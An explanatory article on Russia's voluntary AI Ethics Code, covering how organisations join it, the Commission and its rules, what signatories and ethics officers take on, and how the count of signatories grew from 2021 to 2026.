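# Signing Russia's AI Ethics Code: how organisations join, what they take on and how the register grew

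## What the Code is and how an organisation joins it

Russia's AI Ethics Code is a voluntary set of principles and rules for civilian artificial intelligence, with no legal force. A group of large Russian companies, universities and research institutes first signed it in Moscow on 26 October 2021, and other organisations have kept joining since. An industry association, the Alliance in the Sphere of Artificial Intelligence (the AI Alliance, or the Alliance), led the drafting and now handles applications. A Commission whose members come from organisations that have already signed decides on each application.

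In December 2020 President Vladimir Putin called for an internal moral and ethical code for AI and wanted the profession and business to help write it, the state news agency TASS reported in *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia*. The AI Alliance drafted the Code in 2021 with the Ministry of Economic Development and the Analytical Center for the Government, a state think tank. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko said about 500 experts were involved, according to HSE University, whose legal researchers worked on the text. The Alliance says the Presidential Administration also supported the work and that rounds of discussion took place in the Federation Council (the upper house of parliament) and the Civic Chamber, a consultative body.

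The Alliance calls the Code self-regulation, which describes its legal form but not the state's part in creating it. The president had asked for the Code, a ministry helped write it, and Sergey Kiriyenko, first deputy chief of the president's staff, attended the forum at TASS where the founders signed. The founders included the Alliance's members at the time (Sberbank, Yandex, VK, MTS, Gazprom Neft and the Russian Direct Investment Fund), as well as Rosatom, Rostelecom, the Skolkovo Foundation and several leading universities. They signed with Gosklyuch, a free state service that generates an electronic signature on a mobile phone.

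The 2021 Russian text of the AI Alliance's *Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта* covers ethical questions about creating, deploying and using AI that Russian law and technical regulation leave open. It does not cover military systems. Under its six headline principles, human interests and rights come first, those who create and use AI must recognise their responsibility, and a human always answers for the consequences. AI should be used for its intended purpose and where it benefits people, developing the technology takes priority over competition, and information about capabilities and risks should be as open and truthful as possible.

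### The Commission and its secretariat

The Code only outlines the Commission. The details are in the Commission's rules of procedure, the AI Alliance's *Положение о Комиссии по реализации Кодекса этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (the Regulation), whose second edition dates from May 2022. The Commission has an odd number of members, at least seven, and each represents a signatory. Companies should have about the same weight as scientific and public organisations combined. Anyone from a signatory who wants a seat writes to the secretariat. The ethics officers, whom the signatories appoint to look after the Code internally, then vote, and they also elect the chairman. Terms last two years, with no limit on re-election. The heads of the Commission's working groups automatically hold seats.

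Members meet at least once a quarter, in person or by video. Half the members make a quorum. Decisions need a simple majority of the votes cast, and the chairman then confirms them. Members can also vote by correspondence between meetings. Outside observers may attend but not vote. A member who misses more than two meetings in a row without good reason can lose their seat.

The Alliance is the Commission's secretariat. It organises the meetings, keeps the minutes, runs the votes and does the day-to-day work between sessions. The Commission's chairman, Andrey Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank, a founding member of the Alliance. In April 2026 the Code's website, the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code*, listed twenty-three people on the Commission. They included many academics, from HSE, ITMO, St Petersburg State University and elsewhere, as well as Yandex's director for AI development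 and Stanislav Kulbyatsky, first deputy director general of the Alliance.

It is unclear whether this Commission still has a mandate. The last election on record took place in July 2024, when the ethics officers re-elected Neznamov, according to the AI Alliance's *The new composition of the Commission for the Implementation* (2024). Two-year terms from that vote ran out in July 2026, and there appears to be no public report of a later election. The officers may have voted without the Alliance announcing it, or the old Commission may have carried on. The April 2026 roster is too early to settle this. It includes names that the Alliance did not mention in 2024, such as Kulbyatsky's, but these don't prove there was an election, because the Regulation gives the Commission some power to change its own composition.

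### From application to register

To join, an organisation fills in an application. The online form has fields for a contact person and the signatory, and an electronic signature is enough. The organisation can post the signed paper to the Alliance, email a scan, or apply through a "Join the Code" window on the Alliance's or the Commission's website. It can also apply through state electronic systems. The Regulation gives the example of Gosklyuch, which the founders used at TASS.

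Then the Commission votes. Under section 12 of the Regulation, an organisation joins only when the Commission approves its candidacy, however long ago it signed. Commission members who want to discuss a case can put it on the agenda of a meeting. They can also send it to the assembly of ethics officers or to the Supervisory Board, which sits above the Commission and links it with the state, business and religious denominations. The Regulation contains no criteria for deciding which applicants to discuss or refer.

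Once the Commission has approved an applicant, the secretariat has one working day to list the organisation and its ethics officer in the register, which anyone may consult. The secretariat also has to check the register from time to time. If a signatory breaks the Code, the Commission can propose its removal to the Supervisory Board.

The Code gives a new signatory up to two months to appoint an ethics officer, so the secretariat may have no officer to list by that one-day deadline. In practice the problem may not arise, because the main public list, the AI Alliance's *Подписанты Кодекса этики в сфере ИИ* (as of October 2025), contains only organisations' names and running numbers. Because the list has no dates, an outsider cannot match an entry to a decision of the Commission or find out whether the secretariat meets its deadline.

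The procedure does not require a signing ceremony, but the Alliance mostly reports ceremonies. Twenty organisations signed at the CIPR technology conference in 2022, eleven from the Far East at the Eastern Economic Forum, and ten from Siberia in Tomsk. Presumably the Commission either approves the applicants beforehand or ratifies them afterwards, but the Alliance does not explain which. By July 2024 the Alliance had held more than twenty signing rounds in about two years. The Commission must meet at least quarterly, which comes to a minimum of eight meetings over the same period, so it probably voted on some applicants by correspondence or in batches.

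### Registration or admission

The Regulation describes accession as *заявительный*, roughly "declaratory". Russian officials use the word for procedures in which an applicant declares something and an authority records it. But the next sentence of the Regulation makes membership depend on the Commission's approval, which conflicts with the literal meaning of the word.

The approval rule applies only from the adoption of the Regulation, so the founders and other early signatories seem to have joined by signature alone. "Declaratory" was an accurate description then, which may partly explain why the term is still used.

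The Commission's approval does not amount to a decision on admission, because section 12 sets no standard that an applicant could fail to meet. The section requires no documents besides the application, sets no deadline for the Commission to decide and does not oblige it to give reasons. It does not mention refusal and provides no appeal. One of the working groups has the task of developing criteria for judging whether organisations conform to the Code, but these apply only to organisations that have already joined.

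The Code's own definitions exclude very few organisations. The Code is for "AI actors", its term for anyone who takes part in the life cycle of an AI system. The term covers developers, manufacturers and data suppliers, but also customers who receive an AI product or service, people who write regulations and standards, and anybody else whose actions could affect what an AI system does. Almost any organisation with a computer would probably qualify. Along with Sberbank and Yandex, the October 2025 list of signatories includes a soybean research institute, the Letovo school, two sole traders, the Volgograd planetarium and the Volgograd regional puppet theatre, all of which may have good reasons to think about AI.

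The Alliance does not appear to have published any refusals. This is weak evidence that it has never refused an applicant, because it may announce only successful applications, and rejected applicants would be unlikely to publicise a refusal.

In 2023 the Commission approved applications from 39 organisations together, according to a news item on the Code's website. The AI Alliance's *TechCongress hosts mass signing of AI code of ethics* (2024) reports that 423 organisations joined at a single congress on 18 September 2024. However those 423 were admitted, a Commission of about twenty people with other jobs is unlikely to have examined each of them closely.

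So in practice, joining is a matter of registration, though the Commission can block an applicant. If a company in the middle of a scandal over its AI products applied, the Commission could refer the application for further discussion and leave it there without having to explain why. A place in the register shows that an organisation applied and the Commission did not object, but it doesn't show that anyone examined the organisation's AI systems.

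### Universities, regions and the state

Under the Regulation, the Commission admits "commercial, scientific and public organisations". Companies are clearly eligible, and universities qualify as scientific organisations. Universities have been among the signatories from the start. In 2021 the rector of HSE signed alongside the heads of the big technology companies, as did leaders of MGIMO, ITMO, Innopolis University and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology.

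Some academic applicants are only parts of institutions. The Ural Federal University's radioelectronics and IT institute joined at a forum in Yekaterinburg in October 2024 (AI Alliance, *The signing ceremony of the AI Code of Ethics was held*, 2024). The October 2025 list also includes the Sakhalin branch of a Far Eastern railway university. The Regulation does not specify whether such a signature commits the parent university. On a strict reading, it probably does not.

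The October 2025 list of signatories includes many state institutions. Among them are the Kaluga region's IT agency, the Volgograd region's Analytical Centre, Rosgranstroy (the federal institution responsible for border-crossing facilities), the federal office that reviews construction projects, and several clinics of the Federal Medical-Biological Agency. Under rule 1.4 of the Regulation, however, the Commission does not consider questions about how executive, legislative and judicial bodies, supervisory agencies or the Bank of Russia carry out the Code. This rule and the three permitted kinds of organisation together suggest that no part of the state would be among the signatories.

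On a close reading, these entries do not break rule 1.4, because a state institution in Russia does not exercise state power. It is a separate legal person that a ministry or a region founds and pays to do a particular job. It is less clear that all of them fit the three permitted categories. A publicly funded regional analytical centre is not commercial, may not be scientific, and is certainly not a public organisation in the usual Russian sense of an association of citizens. The Commission has evidently read its categories broadly.

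State signatories include regional authorities and a court as well as subordinate institutions. The Government of the Sverdlovsk Region itself joined at the same Yekaterinburg forum in October 2024. Five months earlier, the Amur region's ministry of digital development, its ministry of justice and the Amur Regional Court had signed at an economic forum in Blagoveshchensk. The AI Alliance's *AEF 2024* (2024) lists them among nine new signatories, with four local universities, the soybean institute and an IT company.

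The Commission's website has a separate list of such bodies. The March 2025 version (AI Alliance, 2025) includes 44 federal bodies, 52 regional and local ones, and one court. Among the federal bodies are 13 ministries, including Foreign Affairs, Economic Development and Transport, and the tax, customs and antimonopoly services. The federal Ministry of Digital Development is not on the list, though one might have expected it to be.

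The list has column headings but no title, so it is an inference that these are signatories. The inference looks sound, because the Amur and Sverdlovsk entries match the Alliance's reports of their signing and the page invites readers to join. The Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* (2025) also includes federal and regional government bodies among the signatories. The evidence for the federal ministries is only the list and that general statement, so it is less firm than the evidence for the Amur region, where the Alliance named the bodies and the occasion.

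Regions take part in very different ways. An English version of the list from March 2024 (AI Alliance, 2024) had 17 entries in the regional column, one of them a duplicate for Irkutsk. Over the following year 36 more bodies joined, 32 of them from Sakhalin, which seems to have signed up its whole administration, from the fisheries ministry to the inspectorate for tractors and other self-propelled machines. Kaluga has its digital ministry on the list of state bodies and its IT agency on the general one. Volgograd appears only through subordinate institutions. Nizhny Novgorod's city administration joined.

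Listing state bodies separately is consistent with the Regulation, since the main register is for commercial, scientific and public organisations. But the approval rule applies to those same three categories, and the Regulation has no provision on who, if anyone, decides on a ministry's application. Once a state body such as the tax service has signed, rule 1.4 prevents the Commission, which is responsible for carrying out the Code, from taking up what that body does with AI, including how it follows the Code.

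There is a good reason for this. A committee chaired by a bank's manager, with a trade association as its secretariat, should not supervise courts. Officials can still contribute in other ways. For example, someone from the Blagoveshchensk City Court sits on the Commission's working group on AI in justice. But a signature from a ministry or a court is subject to even fewer checks than one from a company, which must pass a vote to join and which the Commission can question afterwards.

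The Bank of Russia, which rule 1.4 mentions by name, is not on the list of state bodies. It presented its own AI ethics code for the financial market in an information letter to financial firms, *Информационное письмо Банка России о Кодексе этики в сфере разработки и применения*. The Commission treats the commercial banks under the Bank of Russia's supervision as ordinary companies. Sberbank, VTB, Gazprombank and T-Bank are all on the October 2025 list, so each now has two Russian AI ethics codes to consider.

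## What a signatory takes on

A signatory agrees to follow the Code's recommendations. The Commission's Regulation adds procedural duties, most of which fall on one employee, the ethics officer. An organisation that neglects all these recommendations and duties can lose its place in the register, but neither document provides for a fine or any comparable penalty.

### "Must" and "is recommended"

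AI actors who join the Code voluntarily agree to follow its "recommendations", according to the joining clause in the AI Alliance's Russian text. The Alliance's English version, *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* (2021), uses the same word near the beginning, shortly after introducing "standards of conduct that should be followed". Yet of the 23 numbered rules of conduct, ten use only "must" (*должны*), seven only recommend and four do both. The remaining two cover human oversight, which AI actors "should" provide, and voluntary certification, which they may introduce.

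The rule on discrimination combines a requirement with a recommendation. AI actors must take steps to make sure that their algorithms and data do not lead to intentional discrimination. The Code also recommends that they build tools to detect and prevent discrimination by race, nationality, sex, age, religion, political views or social and economic status. If a recruitment model marks women down because of a quirk in its training data, and nobody intended this, only the recommendation applies, because the requirement is limited to intentional discrimination. Treating groups of users differently does not count as discrimination if the company openly declares that its system does so.

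Many of the code's firmly worded rules cover duties that signatories already have, such as obeying Russian law, or that would be hard to check, such as encouraging safe and ethical AI in line with national priorities. Some have more substance. AI actors must not hand moral choices over to an AI system, must use a system only for its declared purpose, and must not build systems that deliberately damage people's cognitive development.

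But most of the steps an outsider could verify are only recommendations. They include assessing a system's risks, telling users about its limitations and, where human rights or critical areas of life are at stake, telling them that they are dealing with a machine. Both rules under the Code's sixth principle, on openness, are also recommendations. The Code "welcomes" risk assessment by a neutral third party, but only for critical systems in special cases, and only if it doesn't compromise the developer's trade secrets.

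The difference between "must" and "is recommended" has no legal effect, but it might matter if the Commission ever had to decide whether a signatory had broken the Code, since a "must" is easier to break than a recommendation. The Regulation does not address this.

### The ethics officer

Both the Code and the AI Alliance's Regulation state that signatories appoint an ethics officer, which is about the closest either comes to imposing a duty. Only the timing is a recommendation, either on joining if possible or within two months. The Code links the officer to internal ethics committees with "and/or", so a signatory could perhaps argue that a committee is enough, but the Regulation doesn't offer that alternative.

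The Global Digital Forum presents the officers as a distinctive feature of the Russian model and says each signatory appoints one. This is hard to check because the main public list does not name them. Organisations that the Alliance counts through their trade association have no officer.

Under the Regulation, the officer introduces the Code inside the organisation, promotes AI ethics there and keeps management informed of the Commission's decisions. The officer also represents the signatory at the officers' assembly and answers the Commission's requests for information, unless this would breach confidentiality. The Regulation does not define confidentiality or specify who decides when it applies, so a company can easily cite it to avoid discussing a product.

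Besides electing the Commission, the officers' assembly approves the Regulation, so the signatories collectively set the rules that apply to them. The Regulation does not weight the votes, so the officer of the Volgograd puppet theatre presumably has the same vote as Sberbank's.

### The template for officers and committees

Most of the duties that would make the job resemble a compliance role come from a separate document, the AI Alliance's 2023 model regulation on ethics officers. The officer it describes monitors AI systems from design and development through testing, deployment and operation. The officer also runs a channel for reporting breaches of the Code, documents decisions about compliance and reports on the work to the signatory's own management at least once a year. The Commission gets information only if it asks or if the officer volunteers it.

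The officer may request information from other departments, except for state and trade secrets, which at an AI company could cover quite a lot.

An officer may tell the Commission about a probable breach by their employer, the signatory, or by its business partners, and provide the information needed to investigate it. An explanatory note adds that the employment contract should preferably protect officers from disciplinary action for doing so in the interests of compliance. This protection is weak because the employer has to agree to it in advance and can recall an officer early for failing at the job.

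Another note says that the officer should act if the signatory knowingly breaks the Code, and cites clause 4.1.7, which does not exist. The intended clause is probably 4.7, under which an officer who cannot do the job tells the employer and the Commission, and then steps down.

All of this is a template, and clause 1.7 allows signatories to write their own version to suit their industry and structure. The Regulation does not require life-cycle monitoring, a complaints channel, a yearly report to management or a right to report one's employer, so these exist only where a signatory has adopted them. A company could delete the reporting right and, under the rules, remain a signatory in good standing. According to an accompanying note, signatories can even change the 30-working-day deadline for telling the Commission about a new officer.

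The AI Alliance's template for internal ethics committees works in the same way. The Code allows signatories to create such committees for topical or disputed questions. Under the template, the committee meets at least once a quarter and needs two-thirds of its members for a quorum. Members with a conflict of interest do not vote, and the committee's decisions bind all staff. It can also order an assessment of a product's risks. However, management creates the committee, and the chairman has an unusually broad veto, with the power to take a question off the agenda, stop the discussion at any stage or annul a vote.

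### Sanctions

The mildest sanction is a request to replace the officer. Under the AI Alliance's Regulation, the secretariat may ask a signatory to appoint someone else if its officer misses more than two assemblies, or repeatedly fails to give the Commission information without good reason. The Regulation has no provision for a refusal.

The other sanction is removal from the register. A signatory can be removed for breaking the Code or for failing to conform to its requirements, if the Commission has confirmed this. The Regulation does not explain how these two grounds differ. An organisation also leaves the register if it asks to, closes down or goes through most kinds of reorganisation. In cases of breach, the Commission prepares a proposal for the Supervisory Board, which works under its own rules. The Regulation does not provide for a hearing for the accused organisation, and there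 is no warning or suspension short of removal. A removed organisation automatically loses any seat it has on the Commission. Otherwise the damage is to its reputation, and nothing stops it from applying again.

There appears to be no public record of a signatory being removed. As of April 2026, the news list on the AI Alliance's website for the Code reports many signings and two award ceremonies, but no expulsions. It also contains no results from compliance assessments, although one of the Commission's working groups is responsible for carrying them out. There is no sign of a yearly report on implementation either. The Regulation requires the Commission to prepare one for the Supervisory Board but does not require anyone to publish it, so unpublished reports may exist. After five years, outsiders cannot tell whether the lack of recorded removals means that all signatories have complied or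 that nobody has checked.

Members of the public can use a form on the same website to tell the Commission about unethical uses of AI. According to the site, submissions receive a review and a reply, and the most important questions are published there with their answers. The questions shown in April 2026 were general. One was whether people should always know that they are interacting with AI. The Commission answered that disclosure is desirable but should not be a universal requirement, which fits the Code's wording on this point, "is recommended".

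### Benefits

The Alliance advertises a place in Russia's largest self-regulatory institution for AI, on equal terms with leading companies, universities and government agencies. Signatories can help develop recommendations and collect good practice. According to the Global Digital Forum, the work so far includes guidelines on recommender systems, digital replicas and autonomous transport, and a 2024 White Paper that covers 42 ethical issues and involved more than 90 experts.

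A company whose products fall under such guidelines probably benefits more from having a say in their wording than from the certificate. Signing is not required for this, since the Regulation lets outside experts join the working groups, but only signatories have votes on the Commission.

Signing may also bring a material benefit. Under the AI Alliance's text of the Code, anyone who grants support to an AI actor, or deals with one in other ways, "may" consider whether it has joined and follows the Code. The clause also covers dealings between AI actors, so a hospital could prefer suppliers of diagnostic software that have signed. However, it names no ministry, fund or programme, and nobody is obliged to apply it. It is unclear whether signing has ever helped anyone get a grant or subsidy. A funder applying the clause literally would also need to know whether the applicant follows the Code,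 but the register shows only that it joined.

### The "regulatory gift"

Critics see the lack of enforcement as the purpose of the arrangement. In *The limitation of ethics-based approaches to regulating artificial intelligence*, Papyshev and Yarime (2022) call unenforceable self-regulation a "regulatory gift" from the Russian government to the technology industry. In their account, big companies wanted to avoid oversight and used their influence to remove concrete measures from AI policy. They argue that the government allowed this deliberately, because it believed that putting local innovation ahead of consumer protection would benefit the public. Lifting barriers for domestic firms was also part of its strategy for protecting the IT sector against sanctions. They warn that the gift could harm the public by enabling ethics washing, where companies use ethical commitments to look responsible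 without changing much.

The article draws on 50 interviews with policymakers, academics and representatives of AI companies. It appeared online in December 2022, when the Code was little more than a year old. This makes it good evidence of how the system came about and what the people involved thought they were doing, but much weaker evidence of how the Code works now, because the templates for officers and committees, the medical code and most of the signatures came later.

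The Code's wording fits the argument quite well. A company worried about regulation would have little reason to object to outside assessment that is welcomed but not required and that respects its trade secrets. But soft wording does not prove that companies lobbied for it. Papyshev and Yarime themselves note that many governments avoid strict rules for AI because its effects are uncertain, and a cautious ministry might have produced a similar text without help from Sberbank or Yandex.

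On its website, the Alliance presents the Code as a form of self-regulation that builds trust in AI among users, society and the state, and helps government, developers and scientists work together. Self-regulation can also inform later laws. The Regulation gives the Commission the task of proposing new regulatory mechanisms and, where necessary, changes to legislation that take the Code into account. Companies could then test a rule and find its defects before parliament makes it compulsory. *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?*, by Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, places Russia's "hybrid approach" within an international trend towards flexible regulation. All three work at Sberbank, and Neznamov chairs the Commission, so the paper presents the view of people who run the system.

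The argument that the code helps prepare law is stronger than the claim that it builds trust. Trying rules out before making them law is sensible when nobody is sure which ones will work. But a trial is useful only if someone records the results, and the Commission has not published any. The lack of published results also weakens the claim about trust, since users have little reason to trust a company more for signing a code that nobody appears to have held it to.

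New laws would also narrow the Code's scope, because it covers only questions the law leaves open. If parliament required labels on AI-generated images, for example, the Code would no longer govern that question, although signatories would still have promised to obey the law. It is unclear whether any Russian AI law or bill of 2025 or 2026 refers to the Code. If one did, for example by making adherence a condition of state funding, signing would have legal consequences that it does not have under the Code alone.

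### VTB and its two codes

VTB, one of Russia's largest banks, was already on the AI Alliance's list when it signed a memorandum in August 2026 on joining the Bank of Russia's code for the financial market, the news agency NIA Nizhny Novgorod reported in *ВТБ присоединился к Кодексу этики ИИ Банка России* (2026). The central bank had announced that code as advisory a year earlier, in *Five principles for using AI* (2025). The two codes overlap, but what VTB takes on under each differs somewhat.

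| Matter | Russia's AI Ethics Code | The central bank's code |
|---|---|---|
| Telling customers about AI | Recommended where human rights or critical areas of life are at stake | Recommended unless the use of AI is obvious |
| Avoiding AI | Recommended in the same cases: users can end the interaction | Recommended: customers can deal with an employee |
| Human control of decisions | People should be able to cancel significant decisions, where reasonable | Recommended: an employee reviews a decision if the customer asks |
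| Responsible person | An ethics officer | Recommended: a person or unit in charge of the rules on AI risk |
| Complaints | Only in the Alliance's template | Recommended, for both staff and customers |
| Penalty | Removal from the register | None in the text |

For a bank, the Bank of Russia's document is the more practical of the two. It recommends a central inventory of AI models with a risk level for each, a database of incidents, and labels on AI-generated content. It also recommends telling customers what they would need to do to get a decision from the AI that lets the bank serve them. But the bank may withhold this if it has reasonable grounds to think the explanation would make the AI less effective. That could be a large exception, since lenders tend to worry that applicants will learn to game a scoring system.

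The codes also differ on discrimination. The central bank recommends that AI decisions ignore ethnicity, language, race, religion and membership of parties or associations. Its list is open-ended but does not mention sex or age. The Alliance's Code mentions both, along with economic status. As a lender, VTB can hardly ignore economic status, so it would presumably rely on the Code's exemption for openly declared rules.

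Every measure in the central bank's code is a recommendation, and the covering letter addressed them to the whole financial market. VTB therefore had the same advice before it signed the memorandum. Signing mainly adds a public commitment, along with a readiness to share experience and help develop industry standards. Sergey Bezbogov, deputy head of VTB's technology division, gave a commercial reason for joining. He said more transparent rules increase customers' trust, which lets the bank expand its AI services with more confidence.

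The Alliance's Code is formally stricter, because VTB could be struck off its register, but VTB probably has more reason to listen to the central bank, which supervises it. In November 2025 the Bank of Russia (2025) listed monitoring of compliance with its own code among the measures that would increase confidence in AI. It has not moved towards binding rules, and its *AI in finance* (2026) named soft regulation as one of the main directions for the market.

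### The medical code

The AI Alliance presented a separate code for healthcare organisations in April 2025. It seems to need its own signature, because the Alliance reported an official signing ceremony for it on 25 April. The main Code allows for documents that extend or specify its rules for a particular sector, but has no provision that a signature covers them too. Companies also join the Alliance's declaration on the responsible export of AI separately. So a clinic on the main register has probably not accepted the medical code unless it signed that too. It is unclear whether a clinic could sign only the medical one.

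## How the number of signatories grew and what it counts

The published number of signatories rose from about twenty in October 2021 to 1,294 in April 2026. The Alliance gathered the first 400 or so largely through group signings at conferences. In September 2024 it doubled the total in one day by counting companies that belong to two trade associations. These companies declare that they adhere to the Code but have no part in running it. The public lists contain only about half as many organisations as the latest total.

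### The founders

The AI Alliance's announcement of the first signing names the Alliance's six members and adds "leading companies and research organizations", without giving a total. TASS named eleven signatories: those six, Rosatom, Rostelecom, the Skolkovo Foundation, the security company InfoWatch and the property platform Cian. HSE University named seventeen, leaving out InfoWatch and the Russian Direct Investment Fund but adding itself, Innopolis University, ITMO, MGIMO, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, the Institute for System Programming, the Kurchatov Institute and the Sirius educational centre. Skoltech, a technology university near Moscow, appears in RUSSOFT's *Russia's Leading IT Companies Adopt the National Code of Ethics* (2021), a news item from an association of software companies.

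That makes twenty names, of which eighteen are the first entries on the earliest available list of signatories, which the AI Alliance published in 2022. The other two, the Kurchatov Institute and Sirius, are missing from that list and from the later general lists. They may have withdrawn or never completed their signatures, or HSE may have been wrong about them. Eighteen is therefore the safer count of founders, and the reports support twenty at most.

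The number of signatories grew much more slowly than Chernyshenko predicted. On the day of the signing, he said that more than 100 organisations would join by the end of 2021, according to TASS's *Over 100 organizations will sign Code on AI ethics* (2021). Eight joined that November at AI Journey, an annual AI conference in Moscow, bringing the total to about 30. The Code passed 100 signatories in August 2022.

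### Signing at forums

From June 2022 the Alliance recruited at business and technology conferences around the country. Organisations from the host region signed as a group, often with Chernyshenko or a senior regional official present. At the CIPR conference in Nizhny Novgorod, the city administration and 19 companies and institutions signed. The AI Alliance's *Twenty organizations have joined the AI Ethics Code* (2022) lists them. Most were small technology firms. One was Sberbank's regional branch, although Sberbank had already signed as a founder.

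Six days later, twelve organisations signed at an IT forum in the Khanty-Mansi region of western Siberia. They included Yugra State University, a polytechnic college and a youth centre, according to the AI Alliance's *Twelve organizations have joined the AI Ethics Code* (2022). In August, fourteen more joined in Novosibirsk. The AI Alliance's *Technoprom 2022* (2022) lists among them the regional digital ministry, the Siberian Branch of the Russian Academy of Sciences, the mapping company 2GIS and the mobile operator VimpelCom.

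Universities were prominent in the next two rounds. The AI Alliance's *New organizations joined the AI Ethics Code at the Eastern Economic Forum* (2022) shows that four of the eleven signatories in Vladivostok that September were universities. In Tomsk, an old university city, seven of the ten were universities or research centres and three were companies, according to the AI Alliance's *A new round of signing the Code of Ethics* (2022).

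A different group joined at AI Journey 2022, made up of twelve mostly large businesses. The AI Alliance's *New organizations have joined the Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* lists Russian Railways, the petrochemical company Sibur, the fertiliser maker Uralchem and the private healthcare group Medsi among them. Few of the twelve sell AI, but all could be large customers for it, and the Code covers customers too. A year later the Alliance listed Sibur, Uralchem and three others from the group (Rusagro, Severstal and the housebuilder Samolet) as members.

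Later ceremonies were often smaller. The Alliance held one in Tyumen in October 2023 but does not appear to have published the number of signatories. Five organisations joined at an internet governance forum in April 2024, according to the AI Alliance's *RIGF 2024* (2024). The AI Alliance's *New participants join AI Code of Ethics at RIF 2024* (2024) reports that eight joined at the Russian Internet Forum in May, including the online marketplace Ozon and the National Federation of the Music Industry. Four days later, seven organisations, five of them universities, signed at a university awards event in Moscow, according to the AI Alliance's *New entrants join the AI Code of Ethics* (2024). Four signed in Yekaterinburg in October 2024, including the business software company SKB Kontur, according to the AI Alliance's *The signing ceremony of the AI Code of Ethics* (2024).

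The Alliance also recruited federal bodies. In June 2022 Chernyshenko said that 20 federal agencies were ready to join. By August more than 40 had expressed interest, and the Alliance was planning "a big event" for them. No such event appears in the news list on the Code's website, but many of the agencies appear to have joined, judging by the separate list of state bodies.

Organisations that took part in a ceremony did not always appear on the list. Three of the names announced in Nizhny Novgorod (Sberbank's branch, Foxtank Motors and Myagky Son, or "Soft Sleep") are missing from the list published about three months later. Vladivostok's Maritime State University is not on any of the later general lists. Some of these organisations may be listed under other names, and Sberbank's branch probably did not need its own entry because its parent had already signed.

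### The published totals

The figures below come from the Alliance or from officials it quotes, except for the first row, which is a count of named founders.

| Date | Total | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2021 | 18 to 20 | First signing, Moscow |
| November 2021 | About 30 | AI Journey |
| 2 June 2022 | More than 60 | CIPR, Nizhny Novgorod |
| 8 June 2022 | More than 70 | IT forum, Khanty-Mansi region |
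| 23 August 2022 | More than 100 | Technoprom, Novosibirsk |
| November 2022 | 113 | AI Journey |
| 11 September 2023 | 226 | After the approval of 39 applications |
| 23 November 2023 | More than 330 | AI Journey |
| 24 May 2024 | More than 370 | Amur Economic Forum, Blagoveshchensk |
| 27 May 2024 | More than 380 | Russian Internet Forum |
| June or July 2024 | More than 400 | More than 30 new signatories |
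| 18 September 2024 | 820 | International Technological Congress |
| June 2025 | More than 900 | Global Digital Forum |
| April 2026 | 1,294 | Counter on the Code's website |

There appears to be no later public total. The Alliance has often announced new signatories at AI Journey, so it may have announced more there in 2026.

The totals up to August 2022 agree well with the first list, which seems to follow the order of joining. Nizhny Novgorod's city administration is entry 45, so a round of twenty starting there would have brought the total to 64, consistent with the "more than 60" that the Alliance announced. The list ends at entry 100, with the Novosibirsk signatories near the end.

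The figure of 113 that Chernyshenko gave at AI Journey 2022 looks too low. The rounds in Vladivostok, Tomsk and AI Journey added 33 names to the earlier 100, and some medical technology companies had also joined in October. On a later, undated list from the AI Alliance, the twelve AI Journey companies are in places 138 to 149. Perhaps Chernyshenko was using an old number, or the Commission had not yet approved everyone who had signed.

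The next year's jump is harder to explain. The AI Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin* (2023), named after the Sberbank executive who announced the milestone, gives a total of 226 in September 2023, after the Commission had approved the 39 applications. The AI Alliance's *AI Journey* (2023) gives a total of over 330 ten weeks later, though only eleven organisations signed at the AI Journey conference. The AI Alliance's general list from the same month has 247 entries.

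The Alliance was probably adding up several lists by then. The 247 entries and the 27 foreign participants it reported add up to 274, and federal bodies on the separate state list could account for much of the rest. If so, part of the autumn's growth came from a change in what the Alliance counted. The Alliance did not explain its method, so this is only the most likely explanation.

Some totals were also out of date when published. In April 2024, almost five months after AI Journey, the Alliance still gave the total as "over 330" in a notice about five new signatories. Many of these notices end with the same few paragraphs about the Code, and someone may have forgotten to update the number.

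### The mass signing of 18 September 2024

The AI Alliance reported that 423 organisations joined at the International Technological Congress, which more than doubled the total to 820. Most of them seem to have come through two trade associations: RUSSOFT, which had reported on the first signing three years earlier, and the Association of Laboratories for the Development of Artificial Intelligence. The Alliance called these companies associate signatories and said they were the first of that kind to join.

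The Alliance defines associate status as "declarative adherence" to the Code without the opportunity to take part in the mechanisms for implementing it, such as the system of ethics officers and the work of the Commission. Full signatories, which are organisations that apply for themselves, have access to both. Associates cannot vote for the Commission or sit on it.

Ten firms, among them PIX Robotics and Intelligent Analytics, signed "separately" that day. The announcement doesn't make clear whether the 423 include them. If so, the other 413 were associates and the earlier total was 397. If not, all 423 were associates and the earlier total was 387. Either way, associates account for about 98% of the day's growth, or slightly less if the Alliance also counted the two associations themselves. Without associates, the new total would have been around 400.

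Neither calculation quite matches the summer's announcement that the Code already had more than 400 signatories. Counting the ten as part of the 423 gives a closer result, and a few duplicates or departures could explain the remaining difference.

Reports soon stopped distinguishing between full and associate signatories. DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024), a news item from a regulatory information service, says that 423 organisations "signed" the Code and does not mention associates. Its figures come from the government's National Center for AI Development, so it does not independently confirm them.

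Senator Irina Rukavishnikova, who attended the ceremony, said that so many IT companies joining showed developers' responsible attitude to users' rights. In her view, growing voluntary compliance was making the Code's norms universal, and they might later become the basis for federal laws. But associates only declare their adherence, and it is unclear from the announcement whether each company agreed to this or its association decided for it. For anyone drafting a law, the 400 or so organisations that had already joined are better evidence of what the industry accepts.

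RUSSOFT's president, Valentin Makarov, gave a commercial reason for joining. He said Russian companies cannot lead in AI by selling only to a fairly small domestic market, so they need compatible standards and partnerships with each other and with BRICS countries. An association can reasonably speak for its members' commercial interests, but it can't know as much about how each of them tests its software.

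The members may still have some indirect influence. RUSSOFT has its own entry on the Russian list, and its board chairman, Sergey Votyakov, was on the Commission in April 2026.

### From 820 to 1,294

Sixteen organisations, half of them foreign, signed at the AI Ethics Forum in October 2024, according to the AI Alliance's *New participants join AI Code of Ethics at AI Ethics Forum* (2024). Seventeen more joined at AI Journey that year. The total had passed 900 by June 2025, when 33 foreign organisations signed at the Global Digital Forum, according to the AI Alliance's *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition* (2025).

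Another large round followed on 17 September, when 73 organisations joined and three associations took part, according to the AI Alliance's website for the Code. The news item gives no year, but it must be 2025, because the item appears directly above the June 2025 signing in a newest-first list and was already online in April 2026. It is unclear whether the 73 include the associations, or whether the Alliance also counted the associations' members as associates.

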